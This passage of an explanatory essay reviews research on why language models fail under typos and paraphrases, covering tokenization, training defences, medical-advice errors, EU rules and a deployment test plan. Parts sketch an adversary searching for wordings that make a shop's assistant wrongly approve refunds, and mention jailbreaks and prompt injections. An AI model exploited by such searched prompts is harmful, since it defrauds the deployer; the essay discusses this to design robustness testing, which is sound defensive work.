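A count of the overlap would also need a control, such as adding a stray space to the end of the prompt. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them, it strongly favors one answer and never changes it. On the other 20, its top answers are almost equally likely, and any change to the prompt has a 50% chance of changing its answer. Typos then change about 10 answers, paraphrases change about 10, and about 5 questions are in both groups, compared with about 1 if the changes fell at random across all 100 questions. But a stray space would overlap with either group just as much,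 so the overlap would not show that typos and paraphrases share a weakness that other changes don't expose.

When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, either a typo or a paraphrase can change which one it picks. This is a shared cause in a sense, but it isn't specific to wording. A tester looking for a weakness that is specific to wording would have to show that the failures caused by typos and by paraphrases overlap more with each other than either set overlaps with the failures caused by a stray space.

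The test also has to use one model at a time. Cao and colleagues called a request sensitive if the performance gap between its best and worst paraphrases exceeded a threshold. On average across pairs of their seven models, less than 20% of the requests that were sensitive for either model were sensitive for both. If different models are sensitive to paraphrasing on such different requests, comparing one model's typo failures with another's paraphrase failures would show very little.

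### What a typo does to the tokens

The usual explanation for why typos cause failures starts with the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. Common words usually have their own token, but most misspelled words don't, so the tokenizer builds them from smaller pieces. The splits in this table are invented, because each model has its own vocabulary.

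| Text | Possible tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| email | email | Nothing |
| email | em + ail | The split |
| eamil | e + am + il | The spelling and the split |
| message | message | The word |

The model learned what "email" means from a huge number of texts in which the word was a single token. The misspelling "eamil" is split into three tokens. One is "am", and the model learned the numbers that represent it mostly from sentences like "I am tired". The model has to work out from the context that the three tokens stand for one word.

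The second row of the table lets us study the split on its own. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split words into unusual tokens without changing any letters. For example, they replaced the single token "probable" with "prob" and "able". They mostly studied OLMo-2 7B. For comparison, they also tested typos, made by doubling a letter or replacing it with its neighbour on the keyboard.

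Jain and colleagues first measured how far odd word splits and typos each moved the model's internal state at the end of a coding prompt, and found similar results for both. As training went on, the average shift settled down in all the layers (successive stages of calculation) they plotted except the last, where it grew. A trained model therefore seems to absorb much of both disturbances, but some of the difference survives and grows near the output. The researchers also cite evidence that early layers join the fragments of a word back together.

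The model failed to solve the coding problems most often when words in the prompt were split into unusual tokens, less often when the prompt contained typos, and least often when the prompt was unaltered. Unusual tokens can therefore cause failures even when every word is spelled correctly.

Jain and colleagues argue that if typos affected models only by splitting words, the results for typos and for retokenized prompts, which split words in odd places, would have been much closer. They conclude that much of a typo's effect comes from the changed text itself. That is plausible, but the gap between the two results is weak evidence for it. The retokenized prompts contained more tokens than the prompts with typos, so their words were probably more fragmented, and that alone could explain the gap. A fairer test would give both kinds of prompt the same number of extra tokens.

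There are better reasons to think that splitting doesn't fully explain the harm typos do. "Decide form the subject line" contains a typo, but "form" is a common word that probably has its own token, so any harm would come from having the wrong word in the sentence. Gao and colleagues also found that typos harmed a model that read individual letters and so had no tokens to split.

A fluent paraphrase mostly avoids odd tokens because it uses common words, such as "message" in place of "email". Odd tokens may therefore explain part of the harm from typos, but the harm from bad paraphrases needs a different explanation. The two failures could still share a later cause if typos and bad paraphrases both leave the model with a poor internal representation of the request. Jain and colleagues didn't test paraphrases because a paraphrase changes the wording as well as the tokens.

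### Does the model attend to the wrong words?

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation at that later stage. They looked at items that a model classified correctly with the original instruction but wrongly with the altered one. They estimated how much each word contributed to the result, both by calculating how sensitive the model's output was to the word and by deleting the word and measuring the change in loss.

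With the original instruction, the model relied on words in the text it had to classify, such as "lazy" in a negative review. With the altered instruction, it relied less on such words. In one example, a typo that turned "Determine" into "Qetermine" shifted weight from "awful" to the misspelled word. In another, a random string reduced the weight on "good". Zhu and colleagues conclude that altered prompts divert the model's attention from the words that matter.

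The method would tend to produce this result anyway. The attack programs keep the edits that change the model's output most, and the two measures of attention also record how much each word affects the output, so an edit the programs keep will usually score highly on both. The examples also include only failures. If attention moves to "Qetermine" just as much when the model still gets the review right, the shift doesn't explain the error.

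To link this to natural paraphrases, a study would have to compare good and bad paraphrases of the same instruction. A fluent paraphrase has no odd word to attract attention, so a bad one would have to draw attention away from the important words in some other way.

### Do bad paraphrases drift?

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) makes the main claim about the internal causes of failures on paraphrases. Fu and Barez gave Llama-2-13b-chat the requests from RobustAlpacaEval and recorded its internal state halfway through its 40 layers, at the last token of each request. They used this state as the request's embedding, so the distance between two embeddings shows how differently the model represents two wordings. A separate model scored the answers.

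Fu and Barez report that the worst paraphrase of a request was further from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. Performance also tended to drop more on requests whose worst paraphrase was further away, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

The first comparison is flawed because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases but not the original requests. The paraphrases may resemble one another simply because they share a style, in which case even a harmless paraphrase would be further from the original than from the other paraphrases. A better test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the other paraphrases' distances from the original.

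The correlation avoids that problem but is modest. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranking. It also compares different requests, which doesn't help find the worst of the ten paraphrases of a single request. Cao and colleagues tried something closer to that task and found the hidden states of Llama-2-7b-chat nearly useless for telling which of two wordings was better. The two findings are compatible, since distance may help predict which requests are at risk but be almost no help in predicting which wording to avoid.

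A similar pattern appears with typos and word swaps. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) used DeepWordBug to add typos to instructions and TextFooler to swap words, then measured each result's similarity to the original with a separate embedding model. The performance drop rate tended to be larger when the similarity was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.73 for typos and −0.59 for word swaps.

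These results suggest that any change does more harm the further it moves the prompt from the original. This is the best evidence that the two failures share an internal sign, but it doesn't establish that they share a cause. An instruction with ten typos is further from the original than one with two, and it is also harder to read. A paraphrase that slightly changes the task is further away too, but the model scores worse on it because it did a different task. Distance could track the size of the edit for typos and lost meaning for paraphrases. Fu and Barez also measured distance using the tested model's own internal state, which Agrawal and colleagues did not.

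### Training a model to ignore drift

Fu and Barez used their finding to design a training method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP). LAP simulates the drift that a paraphrase might cause by adding a list of numbers, δ, to the model's internal state rather than by writing paraphrases. Training alternates between two loops.

1. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and makes δ as large as possible without changing the loss on a good answer by more than a small amount ε.
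2. The outer loop keeps δ fixed and adjusts the model to lower its loss on the same answer while δ is in place.

In symbols, if *J*<sub>0</sub> is the loss without the added numbers and *J*<sub>δ</sub> is the loss with them, the inner loop solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \varepsilon$$

If the loss is 2.00 and ε is 0.05, the inner loop can enlarge δ until the loss reaches 2.05. A penalty enforces this limit, growing when the loss is above it and shrinking when the loss is below it. The limit is meant to preserve meaning, on the theory that a rewording with the same meaning shouldn't make a good answer much less likely.

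That theory doesn't fit the method's purpose well. A bad paraphrase makes a good answer less likely without changing the meaning. The inner loop excludes such changes and searches for the largest drift that does almost no harm. Training on the resulting δ might still help, but δ isn't a worst case in the sense used for paraphrases or typos, and it need not match any text a person could write.

The table compares the worst win rates on RobustAlpacaEval after different kinds of training. General latent adversarial training also adds numbers to the model's internal state, but without LAP's limit on the loss.

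| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning with added paraphrases | 1.77 | 1.64 | 2.50 |
| Training for the same answer to each paraphrase | 3.09 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| General latent adversarial training | 2.04 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 1.59 | 4.01 |

LAP raised the worst win rate by 0.5 to 4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It was the best of these methods only for Llama 2 13B, and that test used 40 requests. Changing one request from a certain loss to a certain win would add 2.5 points, so the 4-point gain is equivalent to fewer than two such changes. For Llama 3 8B the gain was 0.55 points. In a separate test of the method's components, Fu and Barez give LAP a worst win rate of 4.98 on the same model, instead of 1.99. Because LAP's score differs by 3 points between the two tables, these results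 can't demonstrate a gain of half a point.

Fu and Barez measured robustness on paraphrases but not on typos, so their LAP results don't show whether one defence would cover both. LAP would be a good candidate for such a test because nothing in its inner loop is specific to paraphrases. If typos also push the internal state away from the original, a model trained to tolerate that drift should handle typos better too.

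### Does practice on artificial edits help with real ones?

Two studies trained models on one kind of change and tested them on another. Both compared artificial edits with edits made by people, a contrast that overlaps with the one between typos and paraphrases but is not the same.

The earlier study is *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018). According to *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from edits to the French and German Wikipedias and put them into sentences for a system to translate, replacing every word for which they had a recorded error. Training on artificial noise did not protect the system well against these natural errors. This is a reason to doubt that training on typos will help with paraphrases, since training on artificial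 spelling mistakes did not carry over well even to real ones.

Wu and colleagues got a more hopeful result on a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They replaced each passage with a later version from Wikipedia's edit history and left the questions unchanged. They kept only passages that still contained the correct answers to at least one question. The edits ranged from copy-editing and added detail to vandalism.

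The first models tested were 16 encoders, such as BERT, which read a text and mark the answer in it. The edits did very little harm on the full test sets. No model lost more than 1.52% of its overall score, and the largest loss on any subset was 3.06%, on the SQuAD 2.0 questions that have an answer in the passage.

Wu and colleagues then compared 210 edits that had made at least one model fail with 210 that had not. The types of edit were about equally common in both groups, and the number of changed characters made almost no difference. Some vandalism even helped the models. The location of the edit did seem to matter. The sentence containing the answer was untouched in 71.5% of the harmless cases but only 34.5% of the harmful ones.

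Larger language models had trouble with some of the same passages. Wu and colleagues searched for edits that caused errors in the encoder models, collected them in two sets, and tested newer models on them. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. Falcon-7B-Instruct lost 28% of its score on the second.

Some of those losses may come from damaged questions. People who checked the 210 harmful edits judged 14% invalid because a reader could no longer find the right answer. If the share was similar in the first set, invalid questions could account for GPT-4o's entire 7-point loss. Edits may also have damaged questions in DROP, a test in which models calculate with facts from a passage, and where the scores of 13 language models fell by 22% on average. Checking that the answer still appears in the passage doesn't show that the edited facts still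 lead to it.

Six of the encoder models then got extra training on passages with real Wikipedia edits. The table gives their scores on the first set of difficult passages.

| Model | Original passages, before → after | Edited passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 |
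| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 |

Four of the six models improved on the edited passages and two got worse. DistilBERT's performance drop rate fell from 0.32 to 0.18, mostly because it scored lower on the original passages. On the second set, all six models improved on the edited passages, by 1.5 to 4.5 points.

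Training models on 13 kinds of artificial edit to letters and words also helped them handle real Wikipedia edits, in some cases more than training on the Wikipedia edits themselves. This is important evidence for a shared weakness because training on artificial edits can help with changes that look quite different from them.

Regression to the mean may explain part of the benefit. Wu and colleagues chose the difficult passages because encoder models failed on them. A model retrained from a new random starting point would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would probably do better on those passages even without training on edits. The right baseline would be fresh copies of each model trained only on the original data.

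### Can edited passages stand in for instructions?

The two failures share a cause only to a limited extent. A model can often ignore an edit to a passage if the edit is outside the part that contains the answer, but an edit to an instruction is harder to ignore because the model needs the instruction for every input.

Evidence from the encoder models is even less direct, because they don't follow instructions. Wu and colleagues trained them for one task, so the models didn't have to infer the task from the wording. The success of artificial edits shows that training on altered text can make a model respond more consistently when a text changes, but not whether it would also make a language model less sensitive to how a request is phrased. Many Wikipedia edits also aren't paraphrases, since they add or correct facts.

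### Repairing the instruction first

Agrawal and colleagues attacked the instructions themselves, using six for each of three classification tasks, and compared several defences on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. The simplest defence, self-denoising, gives the model the damaged instruction with some example repairs and prompts it to restore the original before starting the task. The table shows the average performance drop rate for the main versions.

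| Defence | Typos | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| Self-denoising | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Self-denoising, up to five rounds | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Self-denoising by a model trained for it, up to five rounds | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 0.037 | 0.130 |
| Training to align internal representations | 0.053 | 0.113 |

One round of self-denoising removed 79% of the harm from typos but only 25% of the harm from word swaps, probably because a typo like "Eamil" is recognizable as an error and easy to correct, while a swapped word can look like what the writer intended. The specially trained version did better on word swaps, but some of its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test instructions, which may have given it an advantage.

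A fluent paraphrase offers even less to repair, since it contains no mistake. The closest thing to repair is having the model rewrite a request in the way it prefers before answering. When Fu and Barez tried this on RobustAlpacaEval, the average win rate fell from 15.4 to 6.7 for Llama 3 8B, and also fell for the other two models. So rewriting helped with damaged instructions and hurt with paraphrased ones. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models and tasks were different and an open-ended request gives a clumsy rewrite more chances to lose a detail. Still, the results fit the idea that most typos, unlike bad paraphrases, do harm at an early stage, where the model can undo it.

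Voting helped with both failures. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the harm from typos and word swaps by taking the most common answer across several rewritten instructions, and Cao and colleagues found that a voting method made results on paraphrases more stable. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a majority vote reduces almost any error that varies from one prompt to the next, including random noise.

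Aligning internal representations could test more directly whether the two failures share a cause. The method trains a model to represent a damaged instruction in nearly the same way as the original. Sun and colleagues proposed it for reworded instructions, and Agrawal and colleagues later adapted it to typos and word swaps, where it removed about a third of the harm from each. They trained on typos and word swaps together and left paraphrases to future work. Researchers could train one copy of a model on typos alone and another on paraphrases alone, then test both copies on both kinds of change to see whether the protection carries over.

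## Which weakness matters in deployment?

Which weakness matters more depends on who writes the prompts. When they come from ordinary users, the organisation deploying the model should worry most about the wordings people use often, whether fluent or misspelled. But someone who gains from a failure can search for a prompt that causes it and send that prompt as often as they like, so its rarity among ordinary users gives little protection.

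### Frequency and loss

For ordinary users, the daily harm from one class of wordings is

$$H = N \times p \times \Delta \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of requests a day, *p* is the share with that kind of wording, Δ is the rise in the failure rate that the wording causes, and *L* is the cost of one failure. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and 2% of them use a phrasing that raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points. The number of extra failures each day is

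$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.30 = 6{,}000$$

A prompt that always fails but occurs once in 100 million requests would appear about once every hundred days. The common phrasing causes 600,000 extra failures in that time, so the rare failure would have to be 600,000 times as harmful as each of those to do the same total harm. A few failures might be that harmful, such as recommending a fatal drug dose when the common failures are only slightly unhelpful answers.

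The risk has to be calculated differently when someone picks the prompt on purpose, because one harmful prompt is enough if they can find it and send it. If a prompt makes a shop's assistant approve refunds that it should refuse, for example, a fraudster can use it repeatedly and post it online for others.

Finding a harmful prompt takes many tries, so a limit on requests slows the search. The fraudster could search on another model instead, but harmful prompts often lose much of their effect when they move between models, as the typos in PromptRobust did. A limit helps much less if the shop uses a model that anyone can download, because the fraudster can then run the search on their own computer.

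### Who writes which part?

A single prompt can have several authors. In the spam example, the company writes the instruction and the sender of the email writes the subject line. PromptRobust searches over instructions, which a spammer can't change, so measuring what a spammer could do would require a search over subject lines instead.

| Text | Who writes it | What the deployer should test |
|---|---|---|
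| The fixed instruction | The company | The exact wording in use |
| An ordinary request | Users who want a good answer | Common wordings and typos, weighted by frequency |
| A subject line, document or request | Someone who gains from a failure | The worst text that a search can find |

The company can choose a good instruction and keep it, so it needn't worry about the worst of ten alternatives. But it needs to repeat the test when it changes the model, because the same wording may work badly with the new one.

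### The same person, the same failure

If everyone in the earlier example picks phrasings at random, each request has a 0.6% chance of an extra failure, so a person who makes 100 requests can expect 0.6 extra failures. If instead 2% of users always write in the bad style and the others never do, each person in that 2% can expect 30 extra failures in 100 requests, and the rest get none. The daily total is still 6,000 if everyone makes the same number of requests.

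People do have settled habits. They spell "colour" the British way, leave out punctuation or carry over the word order of their first language.

How often a user encounters the same failure depends on what triggers it. If a model handles the word "colour" badly, a user who spells it that way may get a poor answer whenever they ask about colours. If the worst wording changes from one request to the next, as in RobustAlpacaEval, a user with a consistent style might encounter the failure on one request and avoid it on the next. A deployer can tell which pattern is occurring by grouping failures by user instead of looking only at the overall failure rate.

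### Typos that people make

Many tests, including Brittlebench, damage text more heavily than a hurried user would. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard:

1. The tester sets a typo rate. At 10%, the program makes about one typo for every ten words.
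2. The program picks words at random, with a chance proportional to the square root of their length. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. It skips numbers.
3. It picks a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end.
4. It replaces the letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one or swaps two. It swaps only letters that a trained typist types with different hands, because these slips often happen when the hands get out of step.

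MulTypo could therefore turn "email" into "eamil", since the left hand types "a" and the right hand types "m". It would not produce "emali", because the right hand types both "i" and "l".

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences had typos made by MulTypo, and half had the same four kinds of edit made without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages in the results table (the paper's text mentions only seven languages). The exception was Arabic, where MulTypo averaged 6.0 and the other edits 6.6. People still found a third of MulTypo's English sentences unnatural, perhaps because a third of the sentences had a typo rate of 70%.

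Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models from three families. The table shows the performance drop rate for five of the languages at a typo rate of 10%.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| German | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Hindi | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Russian | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Bengali | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

An English-only test would have missed most of the harm to some users. Part of the difference between languages may come from the tasks, though, because they weren't the same in every language. Typos also hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. Qwen's scores barely changed at a 10% typo rate when it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 40% to about 27% at a 70% typo rate.

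How the typos are made also matters. The next table gives one Gemma model's percentage accuracy on the mathematics problems with typos from three sources.

| Typo rate | MulTypo | Edits from Wikipedia's history | Random, ignoring the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 70% | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, MulTypo had the mildest effect of the three methods in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks, although they describe its effect as generally falling between those of the other two. MulTypo may be milder partly because it skips numbers. If the other methods altered numbers, they changed the problems. Some of the Wikipedia edits also replace a word with one that means something else.

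These results come closer to ordinary use than PromptRobust's, but a deployer can't assume the same numbers will apply. Zhao and colleagues put typos in the test items and left the instructions clean. They didn't test errors from phones, where autocorrect can turn a typo into the wrong word. They also chose the 10% setting without any measurement of how often users mistype.

### Patients' messages

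Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested both typos and changes of tone in *The Medium is the Message*. They used 61 questions about cancer patients, with summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. A simple program added typos or extra spaces, and Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in an uncertain tone or a more dramatic, "colorful" one.

Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. Llama 3 8B then labelled whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home and whether it recommended seeing a clinician. Some advice changes between runs of the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and subtracted that variation. The table gives the remaining changes in percentage points. A harmful error is a change towards less care for a patient who, according to clinicians' answers, needed more.

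| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Harmful errors, home care | Harmful errors, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The colorful tone did more harm than typos, even though it contained no mistakes. However, the effect of typos on harmful errors about visits wasn't statistically significant. The colorful messages were also 10% to 15% longer, and a doctor might reasonably treat a patient's tone as information. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports follow-up work, then under review, in which changes in style or tone didn't affect clinicians' judgement.

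Gourabathina and colleagues report that harmful errors on these messages rose while overall accuracy did not change, so a deployer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The *L* in the harm formula depends on the direction of the error, since an unnecessary appointment usually does far less harm than telling a seriously ill person to stay at home.

A second experiment used 1,333 medical cases, some presented as simulated conversations, and measured whether the models reached the right diagnosis. Depending on the format, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, extra spaces by 6.7 to 9.1, writing everything in lower case by 6.3 to 7.7, and swapping the patient's gender by 7.4 to 7.7. It's odd that such different changes lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. As with GPT-5 in Brittlebench, some other difference between the original and altered runs may explain part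 of the loss.

Gourabathina and colleagues use typos and stray spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology, and the uncertain tone to represent patients with health anxiety. A patient who always writes in one of these styles would face the extra risk with every message. However, none of the altered messages came from such patients, so the results show how the models react to a style but not how closely it matches real patients' writing.

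### What rules and metrics ask for

The EU's AI Act also separates accidents from attacks. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples among the threats.

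Neither paragraph 4 nor paragraph 5 of Article 15 mentions paraphrases or sets a failure rate. A customer's accidental typo seems to fall under paragraph 4, and the same typo seems to fall under paragraph 5 if a fraudster searched for it to make the model fail. A checklist on the *Article 15* page of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, also lists robustness reports and cybersecurity tests separately.

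These requirements don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment (law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

The split has practical consequences under the same regulation. Under a new clause, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, some systems that meet the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The clause doesn't mention accuracy or robustness, so a company that relies on it would presumably still have to deal with ordinary errors.

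IBM's software for monitoring AI systems has separate metrics for altered inputs and for attacks. *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) describes a test that paraphrases inputs, adds typos and changes punctuation or capital letters, then compares the new answers with the original one. *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) describes a measure of how well a model refuses jailbreaks, which try to get it to break its rules, and prompt injections, which slip in new instructions.

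A deployer could run both tests and still miss a harmful paraphrase that a deliberate search could find. A reworded request that leads to a wrong refund isn't a jailbreak, so the model has nothing to refuse, and the natural test doesn't search for harmful wordings. The natural test also uses only five records by default, far too few to find a rare failure. It compares the model's answers with each other, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect result.

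The documentation for the natural metric also contradicts itself. Its formula divides the number of changes that altered the answer by the total number of changes, but the page describes a model that scores near 1 as robust. If 3 of 20 changes alter the answer, the formula gives 0.15, while the description implies 0.85. Anyone who uses the metric should check which number the software returns.

### A test plan

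A deployer can run four tests on the same model and settings, and report each one separately.

1. **Unchanged reruns.** Run each unchanged prompt as many times as the other tests run its variants, to get the noise floor.
2. **Real rewordings.** Draw a random sample of requests from the service's logs, with personal details removed, and have people grade the answers. Before launch, when no logs exist, describe a need to people who resemble the future users and let them write the request themselves. Showing them a sentence to paraphrase would steer their wording.
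3. **Realistic typos.** Measure how often users mistype, then add errors to clean requests at that rate. IBM's *Question robustness metric* reports the percentage of English questions with spelling errors, which is a start, but the tester also needs the number of errors per word and separate figures for phones and for each language.
4. **A search with a fixed budget.** Decide in advance how many model runs the search may use, and let it change only the text that an outsider can write. Run the worst prompts again to remove lucky finds, and report the budget along with the result.

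People often rephrase a request because the first answer was bad, so pairs of wordings from the same logged conversation overrepresent failures. These pairs are useful for finding bad phrasings, but the tester should estimate failure rates from the random sample.

The second test also needs results for each kind of wording. Suppose requests usually fail 10% of the time, but the 2% that use the phrasing from the earlier example fail 40% of the time. That phrasing raises the overall failure rate by only 0.6 percentage points. In a random sample of 2,000 requests, chance alone typically moves the overall rate by about 0.7 points, so the problem would probably not show in the average. But the sample should contain about 40 requests with that phrasing, and about 16 of them should fail instead of the usual 4, which is easy to see if someone counts them separately.

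Testing many groups produces false alarms. With ten harmless groups and the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the tests are independent. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. It compares each item with its own altered version, corrects the results for the number of scenarios, and counts a weakness only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses. A deployer could choose the margin from the harm formula, setting a smaller one for medical advice than for film recommendations.

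Some of the tools for the typo test come from *perturber*. It applies one change at a time, includes a control that returns the text unchanged, and marks the edits that a real user could produce. The marked edits include look-alike characters from other alphabets, which few people would type by accident, so the mark doesn't show how common an edit is. A judge model found that, on average, only about two-thirds of the marked edits kept the meaning of the original. The tester therefore has to check that the altered requests still mean the same thing before counting failures.

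The deployer shouldn't combine the four results into a single robustness score. If 1% of real requests fail because of their wording and a search finds a prompt that fails 90% of the time, the average of the two numbers measures neither how often users see failures nor how reliably a fraudster can cause them. The deployer can still use the results together, for example by checking the logs to see how many ordinary users already write a harmful phrase that the search found.
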